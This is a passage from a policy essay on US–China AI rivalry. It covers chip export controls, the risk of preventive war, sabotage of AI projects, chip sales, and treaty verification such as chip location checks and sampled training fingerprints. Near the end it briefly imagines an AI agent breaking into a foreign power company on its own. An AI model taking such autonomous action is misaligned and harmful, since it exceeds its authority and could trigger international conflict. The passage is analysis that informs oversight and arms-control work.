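Fearon relies on much the same logic in his paper for RAND and Perry World House. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy all of a major power's nuclear weapons, or stop every missile. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or deliver them in other ways. A country that fell far behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

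The historical record is somewhat reassuring. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. The Soviets showed no interest, and the United States decided against acting alone, even though the coming shift in power was easier to foresee than an AI breakthrough would be and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, so an attack on it would now be far more dangerous.

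Another reason for patience, according to CNAS, is that a country that builds AGI first would still have to turn it into better weapons, factories or influence, and might fail. A rival that understood this would have less reason to panic. Proponents of containment weaken that reassurance when they say publicly that a short lead could decide everything.

### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known example of economic pressure leading to an attack is the American oil embargo on Japan. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland uses it to support his theory of trade expectations. Liberals usually argue that trade keeps the peace because countries don't want to lose it, while realists argue that dependence makes countries feel vulnerable. Copeland thinks either side can be right, depending on whether a country expects the trade to continue.

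His idea can be put as a sum. If trade is worth B to a country while it lasts, losing it would cost C, and p is the chance that it continues, the expected value of peaceful trade is

pB − (1 − p)C.

Suppose the benefit of trade (B) is 10 and the loss if trade is cut off (C) is 30. If a country is 90 per cent sure that trade will continue, its expected value is 9 − 3 = 6, which gives it a reason to keep the peace. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the expected value is 5 − 15 = −10, even if it is trading as much as before. This is why Chinese fears of future restrictions matter as well as the restrictions already in force.

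Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Many historians believe he meant to let some oil through, but officials under Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not release the money to pay for it, so the freeze became a complete embargo. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and its navy argued that the country had to fight before supplies ran down. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while Japanese forces seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

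This episode resembles the present in two ways. First, officials can turn a president's partial restriction into a much tighter one. Zhou, the Chinese researcher, made a similar point in 2026 when he said that different American agencies had "different practices". Second, a shrinking supply creates a deadline, which favours people who want to act now.

Otherwise the parallel is weak. A data centre can run for years without new chips, but a navy cannot run without oil. China makes most of the older chips that its weapons need, and Washington has not cut off its food or energy. Japan was also already fighting a war in China, and the United States was demanding that it withdraw. Above all, Japan could hope to seize oilfields and use them, whereas China could not capture a working TSMC, because its fabs need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant help from foreign suppliers.

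The parallel with the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan is stronger if, as the case for containment holds, AI will decide which countries have power. Denying China chips would then threaten it with something worse than an oil shortage. Critics who think AI is overrated have the least reason to fear that chip controls will lead to a similar war.

### Taiwan and the silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. On this view, China and the United States both need Taiwanese chips, so China would hesitate to attack and the United States would help defend Taiwan.

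Chip controls reduce China's dependence on TSMC. Companies based in China provided about 20 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about 11 per cent in 2024. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that barring China from TSMC's best chips while America depends on them makes destroying TSMC more attractive to Beijing. Nearly all the new AI chips in American data centres depend on TSMC, whereas Huawei now relies mainly on Chinese fabs. If TSMC stopped production, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China would keep much of its domestic supply.

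If TSMC's factories stopped producing, China would still lose its supply of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes those too. The gaps in the export controls therefore give Beijing a stake in the factories' safety, and closing the gaps would remove that stake. Few officials in Washington would tolerate smuggling for that reason.

The best reply to Thompson is that chips have never been Beijing's main reason for wanting Taiwan or for not invading it. The Communist Party claimed the island decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. An invasion would risk military defeat, sanctions and nuclear war, and a slightly smaller stake in TSMC matters little compared with those risks.

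American fabs could also give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that Washington could hardly protect Taiwan while relying on it for nearly all its advanced chips. Both effects are plausible, because dependence gives Washington a motive to defend the island but also lets China pressure Washington with a blockade. Neither effect should be large soon, since the Arizona fabs will need Asian memory and packaging for years.

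Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 how much output each economy would lose in the first year of a crisis:

| Scenario | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War involving the United States | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Blockade | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 5% |

A war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, much of it from lost chip supplies. That estimate can't account for a nuclear exchange. CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for a 2023 study. The United States, Japan and Taiwan usually stopped the invasion, but American forces typically lost two aircraft carriers and about 3,200 people in three weeks. China's losses were heavier. These losses are the strongest reason to expect peace, whatever happens to chip sales.

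### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would sabotage an AI project rather than let it give one country control over the rest. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The methods range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter governments from trying to seize a monopoly on AI.

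*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, says the United States might threaten Chinese data centres if Beijing came close to superintelligence, and that China or Russia might do the same to America. Containment would then be most dangerous when it was working best, because China would want to interrupt a large and growing American lead.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a country to attack a rival's AI project before it has harmed anyone, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack. This makes the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading in one important respect. An attack under MAIM is a preventive strike, motivated by a commitment problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future advantage.

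Detection is an obvious difficulty, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance. An intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of those bids, but also raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of the harmless projects. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

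Two alarms in three would be false, even with an agency that good.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as going too far. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually. Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has worked with vague red lines before, since NATO never specified exactly which Soviet advance would lead it to use nuclear weapons. But vagueness is more dangerous when the forbidden activity is also ordinary business, because every AI company is trying to build a better model.

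The threat may also not be believable. In his RAND and Perry World House paper, Mueller notes that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. The saboteur also has trouble deterring others, because it has to stay hidden to avoid retaliation and they can't learn to fear a saboteur they don't know about.

Sabotage may not achieve much either. Even the large Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 3 per cent of China's compute, based on ChinaTalk's total. Destroying it would set back one training run, and the developer could resume from a saved copy elsewhere. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more effort into a secret weapons programme.

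Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking it would achieve little. The Cold War powers did something similar when they put nuclear missiles in submarines. But MAIM relies on the threat of attack to deter a bid for dominance, and resilience would remove that threat. Which approach is safer depends on whether an attack on AI projects is a greater danger than what the leading project might do.

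### Planning for extreme measures

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, brought these ideas closer to policy in the CNAS report of August 2026. He recommended that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. He also recommended preparing to steal or copy the technology if China developed AGI first, and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

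TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He called missiles and bombs the most dangerous choice, with the greatest risk of escalation. Stokes was asking officials to think through the options before a crisis, although the headline makes the report sound like a call for bombing. Officials have good reason to think them through, since an exercise might convince them that a strike would fail.

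*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and cited the CNAS report as proof that technology containment had moved towards fantasies of force. The newspaper exaggerates CNAS's influence for its own purposes, but a Chinese official would be careless to ignore a former White House adviser who discusses bombing China. The obvious precaution is to hide and harden data centres, which would feed a security dilemma by making the next American estimate less certain.

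### Does weakness invite aggression?

Supporters of containment reply that it makes war less likely. They argue that wars start when a challenger thinks it can win, so a clear American lead keeps the peace. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war between great powers is most likely when a rising state approaches equality with the dominant one. Hawks often cite the Korean War. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea out of a speech describing America's defensive perimeter in Asia, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians dispute how much the speech mattered, but American weakness in the region surely made the invasion look easier.

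In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that American and European armed forces have fallen dangerously behind in cheap AI-guided drones. The Pentagon aims to produce 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make 10 million in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers expect to make between 8 million and 15 million. He also thinks an AI treaty with China would be unwise because software is too easy to hide.

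Ferguson's evidence supports deterrence better than it supports chip controls. A Chinese general planning an invasion of Taiwan would count missiles, ships and drones, most of which use older chips that Washington doesn't restrict. Putting more of these weapons on and around Taiwan would make an invasion less likely to succeed without threatening China's long-term place in the world. Chip controls add little to Taiwan's defences this year, but they threaten the position China expects to hold in ten years.

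The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about the size of a lead and the other about its growth. In the earlier example, A attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent. If A were already at 20 per cent and expected to stay there, it would expect only 5 from fighting, and B could keep the peace by offering slightly more than that. A large, steady lead can therefore deter the weaker side from attacking, but a lead that is growing quickly and becoming permanent gives it a reason to act early.

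## Engagement: selling chips, trading and talking

Engagement is a strategy of trading and talking with a rival so that it has more to lose from a fight. If China could keep buying American chips, it would have less reason to fear a permanent American lead or to act before that lead grew. Supporters of chip sales add that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's hardware and software will continue to need them. Huawei would then have fewer customers, and Washington could threaten to cut off sales.

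These two arguments pull against each other. In Copeland's theory, trade keeps the peace only while a country expects it to continue. Its value is positive if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, so p has to exceed

C ÷ (B + C).

With the earlier figures, a benefit of 10 and a loss of 30, China would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of its supply. It has good reason to be less sure if Washington wants to use that supply as leverage. China can protect itself by relying less on American chips. If the loss from a cutoff were only 2, China would need to be only about 17 per cent sure, but then threatening a cutoff would give Washington little leverage.

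### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Newsio (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him as wanting Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its American competitor AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

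Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, and told technology companies to stop ordering the H20. Addiction is a sensitive subject in China because Britain fought the country in the nineteenth century partly to protect the British opium trade. Beijing's official objection was about security. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* describes finished silicon left unused at a packaging company.

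On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 per cent share of the proceeds. Within days his AI adviser David Sacks, who had backed the idea, expressed doubt, saying "They're rejecting our chips" in an interview quoted in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

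BIS moved H200 applications to case-by-case review in January 2026. The government collects its share of the sales through an import tariff it introduced that month, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Feith (2026), who had worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that none of them had received an H200 by April.

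Beijing later let in some Nvidia chips. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while another 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason. The announcement came during the scandal over Jensen Huang and a day after BIS filed its rule on rented computing. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts licensed Hopper sales to China in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's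 accounts, unless most of those sales fell in other quarters.

### Can sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, and that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also thinks the chips have to be good, and says in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) that China won't accept degraded ones. Lutnick's approach was to stay one step ahead of what China could make itself.

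Chinese companies do want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, or more than $110,000 per chip, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission. These orders, worth over $35 billion at list price, are the best evidence for Huang's side, since every engineer who works on those cards keeps using Nvidia's software.

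But the companies don't make the final decision. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told them they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. Beijing would get foreign chips for training, which Huawei's chips do badly, and keep the larger, easier inference market for Huawei. Bresnick calls this a portfolio approach, and notes that the Chinese company Zhipu has already trained a model on domestic chips.

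A small calculation shows what the two sides are really arguing about. Suppose each H200 that China buys replaces d Huawei chips of equal power. Then 600,000 H200s would add

600,000 × (1 − d)

If China buys 600,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips and a share d of them replaces Huawei chips, the sales add 600,000 × (1 − d) H100-equivalents to China's compute and take 600,000 × d from Huawei's sales. If d is 1, China gains no computing power and Huawei loses about two-thirds of its expected 2026 output. If d is 0, Huawei loses nothing and China's compute rises by about a fifth, which would shorten its lag by about a month and a half if compute grows fivefold a year.

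So the same chip can't both replace a Huawei sale and add to China's computing power. In 2026 d is probably close to zero. A memory shortage limits what Huawei can make, and Beijing reserves more than half of data-centre purchases for Chinese producers, so Huawei can sell its whole output with or without American competition. Huang's argument would be stronger in the 2030s if Huawei had chips left over, but by then the H200 would be obsolete and Washington would have to allow sales of a much better chip.

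Other industries suggest that open trade doesn't keep China dependent for long. Feith points out that China came to lead in high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries without comparable American restrictions. In rail, China first bought Japanese and European trains, then built its own. This counts against both Lutnick's hope that China will become addicted to American technology and Huang's claim that it takes a ban to produce a Chinese competitor.

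### Selling away the lead

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued after the December 2025 decision that China already has good researchers, data and plenty of electricity, and that computing power is America's one clear advantage. Chinese companies could connect many H200s into clusters that approach the performance of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though at a higher cost. They could then rent out computing abroad and compete with American cloud companies, which would defeat the administration's aim of spreading American technology. Feith likewise says that Nvidia's market share in China is the wrong measure.

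Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" and that selling China chips only gives it a boost while it develops its own.

Bresnick worries most about military use. He cites a study by his Georgetown colleagues of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which include requests for American-designed chips and for AI to fuse sensor data and help commanders make decisions. The documents repeatedly mention DeepSeek, which trains on Nvidia chips. Screening buyers can't prevent this, because the army can adopt a model that a civilian company trained legally. Bresnick concedes that many tasks, such as recognising targets in images, don't need advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not cripple China's military AI.

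Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute defends the H200 decision, arguing that data centres, power and speed of deployment now matter more than any single processor. His argument applies better to the United States than to China, which has spare power but too few chips.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a compromise, a "rolling technical threshold". Washington would sell only chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity, and would hold China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The committee's threshold follows Huawei's progress, whereas Lutnick's "fourth best" rule follows Nvidia's and would give China better chips every year even if Huawei's did not improve. The H200 would fail the committee's test on processing power because it scores about twice as high as Huawei's 950.

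The cap would be harder to apply. If China has an eighth of the world's compute and America 72 per cent, China already has about 17 per cent of the American total. By King's narrower count, which leaves out rented chips, it is below 5 per cent. Officials could find China far over the limit or well under it, depending on whose figures they used.

Huang defended sales again before Congress in the first week of December 2026, a few days after returning to his job. He accepted that national security requires limits, and told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Leaders of both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript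 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). After a ban, two reversals and a halt in 20 months, no Chinese company could sensibly be 75 per cent sure of its supply. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that he expects a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. Despite the source, this is what one would expect buyers to do.

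### Fewer controls in return for stability

Washington can also engage by restricting less, without trying to make anyone dependent. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the controls spread from a few military technologies to whole supply chains. The October 2022 rule counted 16/14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. It also forced American specialists out of Chinese fabs, so American companies now know less about what happens there. Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies, wants a shorter, clearer list of controlled technologies, regular updates based on technical advice, and thresholds that rise as technology improves.

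In return, Washington could hope for steadier supplies of minerals. Triolo thinks China's licensing system for rare earths will constrain American policy for a decade. Lutnick has linked sales of the H20 chip to supplies of magnets, which shows that officials already make such trades. Bresnick calls the result a "tech détente" that may give up a long-term advantage for short-term calm.

The bargain is uneven because Beijing's threat works faster. If Beijing stops selling magnets, a car or missile factory without a stockpile has to stop production, but if Washington stopped selling chips, Chinese data centres would keep running on the ones they have. Washington would therefore be trading chips for a promise that China could break more easily. A shorter list of controls still has merit, because Dutch and Japanese officials would find it easier to enforce, and Washington could drop the least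 useful controls without selling China any H200s.

### Competition with a floor

Sullivan and other Biden officials wanted to compete hard while putting a "floor" under the relationship. The floor was regular contact between leaders, diplomats and armed forces, meant to keep a collision at sea or a misread exercise from turning into a war. This form of engagement relied on talking and made almost no concessions on trade. Biden met Xi in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after imposing the first broad chip controls.

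Military talks between America and China broke down when they were most needed. China cancelled several of them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed to restore military contacts that November. China's government treats contact as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure, while American officials regard it as a safety measure. Still, holding talks takes few resources and doesn't require either side to give up any computing power, so supporters of containment have little reason to refuse them.

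### Restraint as a grand strategy

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, starts from restraint, a school of foreign policy which holds that America is already very safe because of its location and nuclear weapons, and that it mostly endangers itself by taking on distant commitments. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the American homeland. Lonergan and Jensen don't think China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat.

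They still want the United States to lead. They would have it invest in data centres, energy and supply chains at home, use less punitive economic policies abroad, and build looser partnerships among states, companies and investment funds. They also hope that drones and software could replace some soldiers and allow a smaller defence budget. Their call for restraint is more a general attitude than a specific policy, since they don't say which chips Washington should sell to China.

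The argument for restraint depends on nuclear deterrence surviving advanced AI, which Aschenbrenner doubts. Fearon's reasons for thinking it would survive therefore matter to the argument, whether or not supporters of restraint cite them. Taiwan is a more practical difficulty. Supporters of restraint are wary of alliances that could drag America into a war, yet Lonergan and Jensen accept that the United States can't easily move advanced chip production home. Until it does, an American government that stayed out of a war over Taiwan could lose most of its supply of AI chips.

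### Two earlier attempts

In 2000, when Congress opened the way for China to join the World Trade Organization, many American politicians expected trade to make China freer. President Clinton joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall. China joined in 2001, grew much richer and built the world's most elaborate system of internet censorship. In 2018 it abolished presidential term limits.

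Hardly anyone who defends chip sales today promises that they will bring democracy to China, so trade's failure to do so doesn't refute them. But the two policies went wrong in a similar way. American officials announced how trade would change China, and the Chinese government took the goods it wanted and controlled the influence that came with them. It blocked foreign websites while its own internet companies grew, much as it now rations H200s while Huawei learns to make better chips.

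Détente, the easing of the Cold War in the 1970s, is the closer model. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet Union trade and arms control together, hoping to give it a stake in good relations. But in January 1975 a new American law tied normal trade terms to freer emigration, and Moscow cancelled the 1972 trade agreement. When President Carter restricted grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought from Argentina and others, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions in 1981. Grain is soon used up, but an AI chip would keep working for the buyer after relations soured, as the ball-bearing machines that Washington sold in the 1970s did.

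The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* takes its precedent from the arms control side of détente, which is a better precedent than the trade side. The limits on nuclear missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s outlasted the trade agreement by more than a decade. Both sides broadly kept to them until 1986, although the Senate never approved the second treaty.

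## Agreeing with China to limit AI development

The missile treaties of the 1970s were a form of coordinated restraint, meaning limits that rivals accept together and can check. Under a similar agreement on AI, the United States and China would each give up the chance of winning outright, and in return neither would have to fear the other's victory or an AI that nobody controls. The two countries would not need to be friendly, but each would have to fear an unrestrained race more than it valued winning one, and each would have to be able to detect the other's cheating before the cheater gained much from it.

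### When racing pays

Suppose a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The American score comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

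Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster, which gives each country a score of −10. The score for racing alone then falls from 4 to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and the scores for the other outcomes that involve a race fall in the same way.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 1.2 |
| United States races | 1.2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

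Neither side now wants to race if the other holds back, but each would still race against a racer. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because what each side needs is confidence in the other. If r is the chance of disaster, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance p that its rival will do the same is high enough:

p > (1 − r) ÷ 13r.

At a 20 per cent risk, a country needs to be only 31 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. At 10 per cent, it needs to be 69 per cent sure. Below about 7 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, so even certainty is not enough.

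The scores are invented, but they show how much depends on what leaders believe about the danger. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. But President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he believes that, he is playing the first game, regardless of the true risk.

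Inspections can help even in the first game. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if its rival notices in time and starts racing too. If the chance of timely discovery is q, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying once q is above one third. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they have to be quick. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a large training run in 17 days, while 1,000 would need almost six months. An inspector who came every three months would probably interrupt the smaller project but might well miss the larger one.

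### Four proposals

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council, says he would exchange the chip controls for a nonproliferation pact, with the 1968 nuclear treaty as a possible model. He had once supported the controls in a long newspaper essay, but began to doubt them in early 2025, when DeepSeek produced a strong model despite them. He thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how fast a country puts AI to use.

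If the controls achieve little, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. Chinese companies' complaints about shortages suggest that Beijing would concede something, but also that the controls work better than Mallaby thinks. A pact that followed the nuclear treaty closely would mainly bind countries other than the United States and China, because that treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and committed them only to negotiate about disarmament.

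In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for the superpowers to move rapidly to a new détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how dangerous the nuclear competition had become. He adds that with less pressure from China, American AI companies would have less excuse to treat one another ruthlessly. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* argues against an AI arms control treaty.

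The "contain and verify" plan, from a former OpenAI researcher, starts from the premise that building powerful AI first is not enough to win. The United States might build an AI that can disrupt China's nuclear command system, but Americans would still be unsafe if, a year later, China built a less reliable one that could disrupt America's. Each country therefore wants to stop the other from ever reaching certain capabilities, and each needs proof that the other has stopped trying. The plan calls for research into ways to obtain such proof, treaties that use it, and stronger defences for both countries in case the treaties fail. Much of this would be necessary even after an American victory. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement, for example, would do little good if Washington couldn't tell whether China was keeping to it.

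The strictest proposals cap the size of training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, set out these terms:

- No country may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them.
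- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is very low. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times as many. The limit on clusters follows from the cap, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about five years to reach it. A small unregistered cluster therefore could not break the rule quickly.

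Better algorithms would weaken any such cap. If they let developers do three times as much each year with the same computing power, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some AI research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

### How inspectors could check

| Method | What it could reveal | What exists in 2026 |
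|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Researchers and intelligence agencies already do this |
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips | Sellers' records and export paperwork, but no international registry |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | Optional software from Nvidia |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are there and what they are doing | Long practice with nuclear sites, but no AI agreement that lets inspectors in |
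| Recording devices on or beside chips | Whether a cluster is training a large model | Research and early designs |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it is difficult to hide. By the same ratio, 1,000 chips need 1.5 megawatts, which could be mistaken for an ordinary factory's power use. Power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

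Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The US government wants such checks to catch smugglers, and a treaty could use the same ones.

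To find out what chips are doing, Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the owner's declared training runs. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had worked on a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a

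1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

chance of including at least one of them. So inspectors could watch an enormous number of chips by examining a few hundred, without seeing the models themselves.

But sampling can't find a chip that isn't on the registry. Owners of smuggled chips in China have good reason not to register them, though an amnesty might persuade some to declare them. American inspectors would also have to trust recording devices in chips designed by Huawei, and China would have to trust those in Nvidia's. The two governments could instead attach jointly built devices to both companies' chips.

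Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. A state would then have to defeat all six to cheat. But they add that nobody has yet built or properly tested many of these technologies. If Washington and Beijing signed an agreement now, they could count each other's big data centres fairly well, but could not reliably tell what was happening inside them.

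### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no result. The Trump administration's talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. The side that proposes restraint often risks looking weak.

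After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement, which promised another exchange by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

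An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if an AI agent broke into a foreign power company on its own. But neither government defined an incident or specified what it would tell the other, and the channel had no starting date, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Trump also didn't want limits on development. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit he said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi took a somewhat different position in public, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

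Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington filed its new rule on rented computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This goes beyond the 2024 Biden–Xi understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

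However, VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a list of targets that a machine chose ten seconds earlier could arguably count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

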